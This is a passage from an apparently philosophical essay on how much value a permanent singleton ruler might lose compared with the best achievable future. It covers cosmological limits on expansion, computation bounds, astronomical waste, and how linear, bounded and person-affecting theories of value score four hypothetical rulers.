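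A ruler whose power is secure can reflect before settling on its goals, but Forethought warns that people may accept only reflection that can't overturn their favourite beliefs. A religious ruler might let his AI reconsider everything except the existence of his god, and an environmentalist might rule out any conclusion that allowed settling other planets. They would then spend centuries working out the details of views they already held.

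Even an open-minded ruler has to decide how to reflect, whom to consult and when to stop. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers would reach from many starting points, a poor choice of method may only delay the ruler in reaching them. If there are no such truths, different methods could lead to quite different goals, so the initial choice of method could settle much about the ruler's goals even if thousands of years of reflection followed.

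## What limits the best achievable future

How far a singleton falls short depends on how good the future could have been. Bostrom's 2002 paper refers to what was "possible and desirable" without specifying how much was possible, or for whom. "The best future" can mean at least three things, and whether a singleton counts as a mild disappointment or a disaster may depend on which is meant.

### Three meanings of "best"

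The most demanding standard is the most value that the laws of physics permit, regardless of who is in charge or what they know. A lower standard is the most value that a superintelligent civilisation with good guidance could realise. It is lower because such a civilisation would still have to build spacecraft, keep the peace and work out what is valuable.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a third standard, the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This means there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. They measure the value of other futures by comparing them with gambles. For example, a future is worth 60% of the best feasible one if it is as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of near-term extinction. People can use this scale without adding up happiness, as long as they can say which gambles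 they prefer.

Suppose that physics permits a future worth 1,000 units, that a well-guided civilisation could reach 400, and that the future at the 99.99th percentile is worth 100. A ruler who delivers a future worth 60 falls short of these standards by 94%, 85% and 40% respectively. By the third standard, this future is mostly-great, meaning it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one.

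Under the percentile standard, a ruler's score can also rise because the world's prospects get worse, even if the ruler does no better. If the future worth 400 has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening, it sets the 99.99th percentile, and the ruler's future, worth 60, scores 15%. If that chance falls to 1 in 20,000, the percentile drops to the next-best kind of future, worth 100, and the ruler's score rises to 60%.

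Most published numbers concern the physical standard, because physics at least limits how much matter, energy and computation a civilisation could ever have.

### How far a civilisation could spread

The expansion of space is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will eventually reach many galaxies, but more distant ones are receding too fast for it ever to reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now, and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

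Spacecraft are slower than light, so they can't reach all of the 20 billion galaxies that are reachable at light speed. The distance they can cover is proportional to their speed, so the number of galaxies within reach is proportional to the cube of their speed. At half the speed of light, a civilisation could reach an eighth of the 20 billion, or 2.5 billion, and at a tenth of the speed of light, only 20 million.

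These figures assume that the craft maintain their speed. A coasting craft gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes, because space is expanding, and Ord says this can halve its range. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives a range of about 4 billion light years for craft travelling at half the speed of light, roughly half of what Ord's rule for a constant speed implies. Halving the range cuts the number of reachable galaxies to an eighth, so that number depends heavily on whether the craft stop to refuel and accelerate again.

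In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation already spread across the stars could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe with modest amounts of energy. They think humanity could probably do it in the foreseeable future. The project would need few resources because the machines would copy themselves on arrival, so one solar system could supply the first wave. But the machines would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies, slow down at the other end and still work well enough to found a settlement, and nobody has built anything like that.

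A singleton may also want to know what its colonies are doing. A craft could send a report home only from within half the radius of the affectable universe, a region that contains an eighth of the volume. A singleton on Earth that settled only places it could hear from would therefore give up seven-eighths of the galaxies it could affect. To use those galaxies, it would have to send out colonies it could never check on and rely on the goals it gave them at launch.

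Ord bases all of this on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown energy that accelerates the universe's expansion, has a constant density. Physicists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Measurements put the ratio within about 10% of −1. A different value would change how far signals can travel in future, as *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) also points out. Ord expects roughly similar limits if the ratio is between −1 and −1/3, and a very different future otherwise.

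### From matter to lives

The affectable universe contains about 10⁷⁰ joules of mass-energy, but most of it may be useless. Dark energy accounts for 69% of it. Of the matter, 98% is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to collect.

Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes. Matter that spirals into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as light on the way in. A civilisation that found a safe way to feed its stars to black holes could therefore get at least 57 times as much energy as one that only collected their light.

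Energy limits computation through a result known as Landauer's limit. To erase one bit of information, a computer must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasing a bit that could have been a 0 or a 1 makes it certainly a 0, so the memory becomes more orderly. By the second law of thermodynamics, disorder must increase by at least as much elsewhere, and heat carries it away. The radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 2.7 kelvins. At that temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

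To convert a number of stars into a number of lives, we need one more figure. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) puts the processing power of a human brain at no more than about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

1. Within range of craft that travel at 99% of the speed of light, Sandberg and colleagues estimate that there are 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms of stars.
2. If black holes convert 5.7% of this mass, the formula E = mc² gives about 10⁶⁶ joules.
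3. At 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules each, this pays for about 4 × 10⁸⁸ erasures.
4. A century is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so a hundred-year life takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If each operation erases one bit, the energy supports about 10⁶² lives.

With starlight alone, the total would be 2 × 10⁶⁰ at most. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that humanity could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, which could support about 10⁵⁸ digital minds, or 10³⁵ biological people. His digital figure is 10,000 times smaller than 10⁶², but the true limit could also be far higher than 10⁶². A computer that keeps enough information to run every step backwards does not have to erase anything as it calculates. It must use the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle only when it clears memory or corrects errors. If only one operation in a million erased a bit, the same energy would support 10⁶⁸ lives.

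### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather its resources and then "aestivate", or lie dormant until the universe is colder, as some animals do through a hot summer. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature will level off at roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, because the accelerating expansion produces faint radiation. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy at that point would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe today. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we see no aliens because the oldest civilisations are already aestivating.

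They don't expect anyone to get the full benefit. A civilisation the size of a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, would have to wait 100 quadrillion years for the heat to escape after each erasure at the lowest temperature. In their more realistic version, the civilisation runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvins and uses about as much power as one large power station produces today. The background will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and an erasure would then take nearly 300 million times less energy than it does now.

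A civilisation can sleep this long only if everyone in it agrees to, since any group that would rather live now could use the energy early. Sandberg and colleagues therefore assume that sleeping civilisations have solved their coordination problems, and call them singletons in Bostrom's sense. If their physics is right, a divided world might fall far short of the physical maximum, and so might an impatient ruler, even one whose other goals were good.

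Hanson doubts that a ruler could lock in its values, and Riedel helped make the case that one could, but both joined the physicist Charles Bennett in disputing the physics of the aestivation hypothesis. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that the resource a computer uses up when it erases a bit is negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

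Heat flowing from a hot rock to a cold one can drive an engine that clears a computer's memory and moves the memory's disorder into the cold rock. This can continue until both rocks are equally warm. Nothing goes into the background radiation, so its temperature makes no difference. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed, in effect, that the background was the only place to put the disorder.

The universe today contains both hot and cold objects, so a civilisation could start by using up these temperature differences and lose nothing by not waiting. Waiting would help only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had let that matter settle at a single temperature. It could then exploit only the difference between its own temperature and that of the background, which grows as the background cools. Bennett and colleagues therefore accept that a civilisation could gain by waiting at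 that late stage, but not that it has to sleep now to do so. They add that their simple model leaves out much of what happens to radiation in an expanding universe, and that a better model might undermine both arguments.

The objection from Bennett and colleagues looks correct, but it doesn't settle how large the late bonus would be. Ord doubts that hardware could work reliably at such temperatures. A ruler who leaves the stars alone for a trillion years is sensibly patient if Sandberg and colleagues are right, but is wasting negentropy if Bennett and colleagues are right.

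### What the galaxies are for

The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that about 10¹⁰ biological people could live around an average star, which gives 10²³ people at any one time. Alternatively, a civilisation could build a planet-sized computer at each star, which he assumes could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If running a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, these computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once.

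The second figure is 10¹⁵ times the first, although the stars are the same. By comparison, raising the speed of the spacecraft from 50% to 99% of the speed of light multiplies the mass within reach by only 36, according to Sandberg and colleagues. A ruler that conquered every reachable galaxy could still do worse than one that used a single supercluster well.

More minds do not necessarily create more value, though. If computers can't be conscious, 10³⁸ simulated people would have no value in themselves, and the biological population would be the better choice. The same energy might also produce more value if it supported something other than ordinary human lives. Extra wealth does little today for people whose basic needs are met, but Bostrom thinks future technology could turn resources into wellbeing by, for instance, enlarging people's minds or letting them live indefinitely.

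Suppose a civilisation could build minds that used a thousand times as much computing power as a human mind. If one such mind's life were worth a million human lives, a ruler who filled the galaxies with human-sized minds would lose 99.9% of the achievable value. If it were worth only a hundred human lives, a ruler who built the larger minds would lose 90%. We don't know which choice would be the mistake, because nobody has encountered such a mind.

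For some goals, most galaxies would also be of little use where they are. Sandberg and colleagues note that if the point of civilisation were knowledge that everyone shared, settling far beyond one's own supercluster would add little, because the expansion of space will eventually cut the settlements off from one another. They calculate that bringing the matter home instead would burn most of it as fuel, leaving only about 8% of the reachable mass, though that would still be some 2,700 times as much as one supercluster contains. A ruler who wanted only as many happy lives as possible could leave the matter where it was.

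We can therefore use physics to work out how many operations a civilisation could perform, but not how much they would be worth. A well-guided civilisation would have to find the best use of those operations for itself. It might settle on a use worth a thousandth as much as the best one and never find out.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates the loss from settling space late, not from settling it badly. If the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds for a century, then every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological people, the loss is still over ten trillion lives a second. Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, that a life is not worth less because many others exist, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived.

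Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, should care about safety far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions might speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades. In a future a billion years long, a 1% chance of losing everything reduces the expected value as much as a delay of 10 million years. Since a bad singleton is also an existential risk by his definition, avoiding one would justify a very long delay. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use his title for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion.

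Ord reaches a similar conclusion by counting galaxies. About three a year pass permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of those still reachable. A million years of delay would lose 0.02% of them, 100 million years about 2%, and 10 billion years about 80%. He argues that a year's delay is worth it if it improves what civilisation does in each galaxy by more than one part in five billion.

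This makes reflection look cheap. In the earlier example, a sincere ruler had to answer ten moral questions, and reflection raised its chance of getting them all right from 11% to 82%. If it took a million years to reflect, it would lose one galaxy in 5,000. By contrast, a ruler whose permanent choice wastes 80% of the achievable value does as much damage as a delay of 10 billion years. (This comparison takes the linear view, on which value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use.)

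A civilization that waits risks losing more to an existential catastrophe than to receding galaxies. If the risk of a natural existential catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per century, then a thousand years on Earth carries a 0.1% chance of losing everything. In that time 0.00002% of the galaxies recede out of reach, so the expected loss from catastrophe is 5,000 times as large. Dangers that people create would add to the risk, and a rival might claim the galaxies first. Thinking for a very long time is therefore worth the risk only if the ruler has first made itself and its subjects safe.

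Waiting also looks worse to anyone who cares mainly about people already alive. Bostrom says a utilitarian with this view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the deaths from old age that a delay would bring. If a ruler reflected for a million years before developing a cure for ageing, the cure would come too late for everyone alive today.

### Value beyond the reachable universe

All these limits assume that a civilisation can affect only what its spacecraft and signals can reach. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Wei Dai, 2018) suggests that this assumption may leave out most of what is at stake. If many universes exist, some may have vastly more computing power than ours, and computers in them may be running simulations of our universe. Our descendants might then escape a simulation through a flaw in its software, or the beings running it might let them out from kindness or a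 wish for company. Our descendants might also affect a richer universe without going there, if beings in it worked out what we would decide and acted on it.

Wei Dai would have a superintelligence first determine whether any of this is advisable, then spend part of our universe's resources searching for such opportunities. He worries that it would be very easy to go wrong, because most of the questions are philosophical and no experiment could reveal a mistake. A singleton that had banned philosophy to protect its goals could hardly begin to answer them. If the opportunity were real, a ruler who used all 20 billion galaxies perfectly but never looked beyond them might still miss almost all the achievable value.

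Wei Dai is unsure whether the argument is a form of Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the wallet. Wei Dai says he isn't asking anyone to make such a sacrifice yet, only to put civilisation in a position to find out what it should do.

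Physics seems to rule out an infinite reward within our own universe. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if the expansion keeps accelerating, erasing a bit will always require some minimum energy, so a civilisation with finite resources can perform only finitely many erasures. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), Krauss and Starkman find it implausible that material life could last for ever in any universe, but they leave open the possibility that strong gravity might let life or information cross seemingly absolute boundaries.

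If infinite value is possible, we can no longer say what share of the best achievable future a singleton has achieved. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinitely good future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than any finite future, however certain. A paradise for 10⁶² people and a prison for ten would then both be worth 0% of the best. If the singleton's own future were infinitely good too, its share would be infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Moorhouse and MacAskill list wrong decisions about infinite value among the ways a civilisation could lose most of what it might have had. Bostrom sets aside the possibility of affecting infinitely many people in a footnote, and anyone who states a singleton's loss as a percentage has to set aside infinite value too.

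## How large the gap is on different theories of value

A ruler could leave all but one star system empty and still give its subjects wonderful lives. Whether that future would lose almost all of the achievable value or hardly any of it depends on how value grows with resources, which we can't learn from physics. So the argument's fourth premise, that a future which misses the best goals is worth far less than the best future, may be true on one theory of value and false on another.

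Four imaginary rulers illustrate the differences. A civilisation starting from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, or 2 × 10²¹ star systems if each galaxy has 100 billion. Suppose the best feasible future puts every system to the best possible use, and whatever each ruler does is permanent.

- Ruler A puts one system to the best possible use and leaves the rest empty.
- Ruler B uses every system, but gets only a thousandth of the value each could yield.
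- Ruler C puts a tenth of the systems to the best possible use and wastes the others.
- Ruler D puts every system to the best possible use except one in a million, which it fills with suffering.

A's subjects live as well as anyone could. B has probably made a moral error that even a well-meaning ruler could make, such as creating the wrong kind of minds. C knows how to use a galaxy well but has no interest in most galaxies. D has done almost everything right, but its empire contains 2 × 10¹⁵ star systems filled with misery, 20,000 times the number of stars in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

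### What a score of 0.1 means

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future worth 0.1 is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of near-term extinction. Equal steps are equally valuable, so improving a future from 0.1 to 0.2 does as much good as improving one from 0.45 to 0.55. The 0.5 threshold for a mostly-great future is only a convenient marker.

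The method works for any moral view whose ranking of gambles meets four conditions. Any two gambles are comparable. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. If X is better than Y, a coin toss between X and some third outcome is better than a coin toss between Y and that outcome. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind can represent any ranking that meets these conditions.

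Someone who scores a future at 0.1 doesn't have to choose a gamble over it. She may think a 20% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better, and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

A benchmark based on percentiles can fall when the world's prospects get worse, which would make a bad ruler look better. A note in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collection that contains the essay, describes a way to avoid this, which is to pick the best feasible future from the standpoint of an observer who knows far more than we do but can't predict chaotic events. That future remains the benchmark even if the odds of reaching it change.

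### When one flaw spoils the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. In this model, a future can do well on most factors and still have little value. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. A galaxy full of happy, free clones might have similarly low value if diversity matters.

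Now suppose that there are five factors, each independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is one half multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.03. In this model they treat the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future. Only about 1.5% of draws reach even half of that, and the median draw, at 0.009, is worth about 2% of it. (Their definition elsewhere uses the 99.99th percentile. That would raise the best to about 0.64 and lower the share of draws that reach half of it to about 0.6%.)

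Multiplying the factors produces most of this result. If value were the average of the same five factors, about 69% of draws would reach half of the 99.9th percentile. The case for multiplying rests on analogies. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as if it were a product of many causes, and a person who is severely depressed but has everything else may have a life much closer to the median than to the best. The depression example seems right, but we can't infer from it whether a civilisation that lacked diversity would lose most of its value or only a fifth.

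The independence assumption fits a singleton particularly badly, because one agency settles everything and, as with the ten moral questions, good judgement on one matter probably goes with good judgement on the rest. If the five factors were always equal, about 13% of draws would be mostly-great, nearly nine times as many as before.

The uniform spread matters even more. It makes a factor of 0.1 as likely as a factor of 0.9, as if the ruler chose at random. If each factor instead fell between 0.8 and 1, the average product would be 0.59 and nearly every draw would be mostly-great. Nobody knows which spread is closest to the truth, so the 1.5% figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of the actual probability.

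One commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if value is a product of very many factors, fixing one of them might raise the future from 10⁻¹⁰ of the best to only 10⁻⁹, a tenfold gain that still leaves it nearly worthless by comparison. The commenter thought much more was at stake in a world that would otherwise get everything right, because a capricious permanent dictatorship could spoil it. MacAskill agreed for a model with 100 factors, but not necessarily for one with five. He added that people might be able to improve all the factors together.

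### If value grows in proportion to resources

On a linear view, such as classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, each star system adds the same amount of value whatever happens in the others. Ruler A then scores one part in 2 × 10²¹, or 5 × 10⁻²², B scores 0.001, and C scores 0.1. If a system of suffering is as bad as a well-used system is good, D scores 0.999998, because it loses a millionth of the good and the suffering cancels another millionth.

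So on this view, D's future is near-best, and those of A, B and C fall far short of mostly-great. A ruler could reach the halfway mark by using half of all systems perfectly, or all of them half as well as possible, but not by falling well short in both respects. The fourth premise is plainly true of A, B and C.

B's low score depends on the best use of a system being a thousand times better than the use B has found. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such gaps are likely, because the value of different uses probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest. Personal fortunes and city populations are distributed this way. The best arrangement of matter might be the size of a planet, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube. A ruler would have to find it among an astronomical number of alternatives and then make as many copies as possible.

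Their evidence about experience is weak. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy gave him. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, this makes each second worth about 60 million ordinary ones, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half of people said the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But people may remember intensity poorly, and an experience's value need not be proportional to its intensity. The better argument is that human brains are very alike, so we may learn little from even our most extreme experiences about what other minds could feel.

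They add that uncertainty about the tail is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed. Whether it does depends partly on which use's value we hold fixed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use of a system is twice as good as a ruler's, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. If we count the ruler's use as one unit, the best use has an expected value of about 102 units, and the ruler achieves 1% of that. If we count the best use as 1 in both cases, the ruler's expected score is 45%. Both calculations are correct. The first gives more weight to the unlikely case because much more value is at stake there, and someone choosing how to use a galaxy should care about that. But there is still a 90% chance that the ruler's future is half as good as the best.

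Value need not grow linearly with resources. If it grew faster than resources, it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction just to settle space slightly sooner, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find very implausible. They also set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, because these share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views. Some of the rulers would still score much higher on such views. If value follows the logarithm of one plus the number of well-used systems, B scores 0.86 and C scores 0.95, but A scores only 0.014.

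### If the universe as a whole has a ceiling

On a bounded view, value can't exceed some limit however many resources a civilisation uses. A ruler might therefore reach most of the achievable value with a small part of the available resources, depending on what the limit applies to.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it most natural to apply the limit to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. If so, anything we do adds only a tiny fraction to the total value. The curve relating resources to value is nearly straight over such a small range, so in practice the value we add is roughly proportional to the resources we use well.

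The formula *x*/(*x* + 1) illustrates this, where *x* is the number of well-used systems in the whole universe. It is 0 when *x* is 0 and approaches 1 as *x* grows. Suppose aliens have already produced 10³⁰ such systems. Our 2 × 10²¹ would increase that number by two parts in a billion. The curve is almost straight over so small an increase, so A still achieves about 5 × 10⁻²² of what we could add, B about 0.001 and C about 0.1, as on the linear view.

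However, the relative weight of good and bad may change. Suppose the theory applies the same formula to the universe's suffering and subtracts the result, and that aliens have produced a thousand times as many good systems as bad ones. At the point the universe has reached, the curve for suffering is then a million times steeper than the curve for good, so one extra bad system would remove as much value as a million extra good systems would add. D, which has one bad system for every million good ones, would be almost exactly as valuable as extinction.

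### If only our own contribution has a ceiling

A different kind of bounded view looks only at the difference that humanity makes and puts a limit on that. Let *r* be the number of systems a ruler uses as well as possible, counting B's at a thousandth each, and let the value of the good be:

*r*/(*r* + 1)

One perfect solar system is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and the rest of the affectable universe adds less than 0.1. Someone holds something like this view if they think one solar system of free, happy people would be about as good a future as anyone could want.

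The theory also has to account for suffering. It can apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, or it can subtract the bad from the good first and apply the formula to the difference. The choice hardly affects the results for the first three rulers, but it almost entirely determines the result for D.

| Ruler | Linear view | Bounded, separate sums | Bounded, joint sum |
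|---|---|---|---|
| A: one system, used perfectly | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: every system, at a thousandth of the best | 0.001 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| C: a tenth used perfectly, the rest wasted | 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| D: all used perfectly, except one in a million for suffering | 0.999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | almost 1 |

When good and bad are summed separately, D falls from first place to last, while the other three do far better than on the linear view. A reaches the halfway mark, and B has a near-best future because its enormous territory makes up for how poorly it uses that territory. The value of D's good systems almost reaches the upper limit, but the disvalue of its 2 × 10¹⁵ systems of suffering almost reaches the lower limit, so the two nearly cancel.

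A far smaller amount of suffering would spoil D's future. *Better Futures* puts the threshold at one part in 10²². It assumes 10²² stars are within reach, so one star system's worth of suffering in the whole affectable universe would keep the future from being mostly-great. A ruler could hardly keep suffering below that level without monitoring every settlement in every galaxy forever.

A view with separate sums also has trouble with very bad worlds. Suppose a world contains 1,000 systems of suffering and nothing good. Its value is about −0.999, so no amount of further suffering can lower it by more than 0.001. Adding two thousandths of a well-used system would raise it by almost 0.002. On this theory, adding that small amount of happiness would improve the world even if every other galaxy were filled with torture at the same time. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this totally wrong, and they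 prefer a version with no lower limit on the badness of suffering. But if each system of suffering subtracts a full unit, D's score drops from nearly 0 to −2 × 10¹⁵.

The shortfalls are much smaller on a joint sum. D scores almost 1 because it has so much more good than bad, and all four rulers are at or above the halfway mark. If this is the right theory, the fourth premise is false for a wide range of singletons. They could waste most of the universe, use it badly or tolerate a great deal of suffering without losing much value.

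But a joint sum gives strange results when good and bad are nearly balanced. A fifth ruler might have 10²⁰ systems of suffering and 10²⁰ + 1 of perfect happiness. Only the difference of one system counts, so this future scores 0.5, the same as A's. Without that one system, it would be worth no more than extinction. It is hard to believe that one solar system could matter so much in an empire of a billion galaxies.

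Another problem with both versions is that they count only what we add and leave out what else the universe contains. Suppose aliens have produced either no well-used systems or three, with equal chances. A steady plan would add four either way, so the universe would end up with four or seven. A variable plan would add eight if the aliens had produced none and two if they had produced three, so the universe would end up with eight or five. The variable plan is at least as likely as the steady plan to reach any given total, and more likely to reach five or eight. Yet the formula gives the variable plan a lower average score, 0.78 against 0.80 for the steady plan.

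Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if, on that view, many likely futures come close to the best, and "fussy" if few do. They conclude that only the joint sum with a low limit on our own contribution is easygoing, and that its faults make it implausible. This argument by elimination works only if those faults are worse than the faults of the remaining views, and the linear view also has a serious fault.

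### When the ruler is worse than nothing

Some singletons would be worse than extinction, and Bostrom allowed for this when he wrote that an upload's rule might be worse than worthless. These futures have negative scores. One can still find the score with a gamble between the future in question and the best feasible one, but the certain option is now extinction. If the gamble is exactly as good as extinction when the chance of the best future is 50%, the bad future is worth −1. If that chance has to be 90%, the bad future is worth −9.

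The more heavily suffering counts, the less of it a ruler has to create before its future is worse than extinction. On a linear view that weights suffering and happiness equally, a ruler would have to devote half its resources to suffering to be no better than extinction, assuming it put the rest to the best use. In a note in *Better Futures*, MacAskill reports from draft work that bad things should perhaps count 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. At ten times, the ruler would reach that point by spending about 9% of its resources on suffering. D would still have a near-best future, because it spends only one millionth of its resources on suffering. On the linear view, D's future would be worse than extinction only if suffering counted more than about a million times as much as happiness.

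The worst future may also be much further below zero than the best is above it. To illustrate views with an upper limit on value but no lower one, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a ruler would produce it would then reduce expected value by as much as the best future is worth. On the version where each system filled with suffering subtracts a full unit, a one in 10¹⁸ chance that a ruler would fill all 2 × 10²¹ systems with suffering would reduce expected value by 2,000 times the value of the best future. Extinction would begin to look attractive on such a view, which gives Moorhouse and MacAskill another reason to doubt it.

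### Views that do not fit the scale

Many people would refuse to rank all these futures in a single order. Someone comparing a singleton that fills the galaxies with scholars to one that fills them with close-knit families may think neither future is better, but also deny that they are equally good. If the two were exactly equal, slightly improving the scholars' lives would make their future the better one, but this person wouldn't think it did.

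Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views on which all outcomes are comparable, and they acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. A view on which some outcomes are incomparable could still use gambles to value a future, but the result might be a range instead of a single number. Suppose the scholars' future is clearly better than any gamble with less than a 20% chance of the best future, clearly worse than any with more than a 70% chance, and not comparable with those in between. The loss is then between 30% and 80%, and there may be no fact about where in that range it falls. The fourth premise would hold for a ruler whose whole range was low, such as A on a linear view, but it would have no definite truth value for many others.

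A large gap is harder to establish on person-affecting views, which hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Creating a happy person does not benefit her, on these views, because she would not otherwise have existed to miss out. If so, 2 × 10²¹ systems full of new people are no better than one. Suppose that A moves everyone now alive to its perfect system and lets them live there for as long as they like. A has then achieved almost everything that matters on such a view, and its empty galaxies are no loss.

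D would fare worse. Many people who see no value in creating happy lives still think it bad to create miserable ones. On that view, the suffering in D's 2 × 10¹⁵ bad systems would count against D, and the happiness of people who would not otherwise have existed could not make up for it. D's future might easily be worse than extinction, even though everyone now alive enjoyed it.

A person-affecting view can't give new happy lives a value of zero and still rank all outcomes on a single scale. If creating Ann with a good life is exactly as good as not creating her, and so is creating her with an excellent life, then the two lives must be equally good. But the excellent life is obviously better for her. To avoid this, the view has to treat some outcomes as incomparable or let the ranking of two outcomes depend on what else is possible. Either way, how far a ruler has fallen short can't be measured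 by a single number.

### Averaging the theories

Someone who is unsure which theory is true might average the scores the theories give. If they think the linear view and the bounded view with separate sums are equally likely, A's average score is 0.25, C's is 0.55, and B's and D's are both about 0.5. None of the four then looks nearly as bad as losing 99.9% of all value.

But this average assumes that as much is at stake on one theory as on the other, since it gives the best feasible future a value of 1 on both. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is arbitrary. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If this way of averaging were right, people should then have given the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight when considering anything of a fixed size, such as the fate of one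 planet. It would be absurd to take the linear view less seriously on learning that more value was possible.

The two theories could instead be scaled to agree about small amounts. The formula *r*/(*r* + 1) at first rises at the same rate as *r*, so a thousandth of a well-used system is worth about a thousandth of a unit on either view. The best future is then worth 2 × 10²¹ units on the linear view and 1 on the bounded view. For anyone who gives the linear view even a modest probability, it then settles nearly every question. A falls back to about 10⁻²¹ of the best, and D returns almost to the top. Even if each bad system subtracted a full unit on the bounded view, D would lose only 2 × 10¹⁵ units, about a millionth of what it gains on the linear view.

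Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion with two other methods, though they don't want to push it hard. They think that in choices between futures better than extinction, unbounded views should usually carry more weight than bounded ones. A note in *Better Futures* gives an ingenious reply, but it relies on a hypothetical bargain that nobody actually made. Before anyone knew what the world was like, a person with unbounded values would have wanted the most influence in the worlds where the most value was possible. Far more value may be possible in some other worlds than in ours, so she would have traded away her influence here for influence there.

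### Preferring a gamble to a wonderful certainty

The linear view's serious fault is fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a vast good to any certain good. A's future is much like the peaceful, happy society that is many people's idea of utopia. On the linear view, that future is worse than a gamble with one chance in 10²¹ of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, because 10⁻²¹ is twice A's score. Almost nobody believes this when they picture the two options.

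The same problem appears with far less extreme odds. If most futures are worth less than 0.6, we should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* reports that its authors' intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed utopia over a 10% chance of the best future. Losing that gamble means extinction in a few hundred years, so the preference doesn't come merely from a wish to protect people now alive. The paper nonetheless concludes that this intuition is mistaken.

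They have some reason to distrust it. People are insensitive to scale, so a galaxy of happiness doesn't feel billions of times better than a planet of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare our idea of utopia to the things we expect to make us happy. Someone who thinks life would be almost perfect with a better job may get one and soon notice how much is still missing. The inhabitants of A's system might likewise come to see how much better the world could be, although a ruler could design them to be content.

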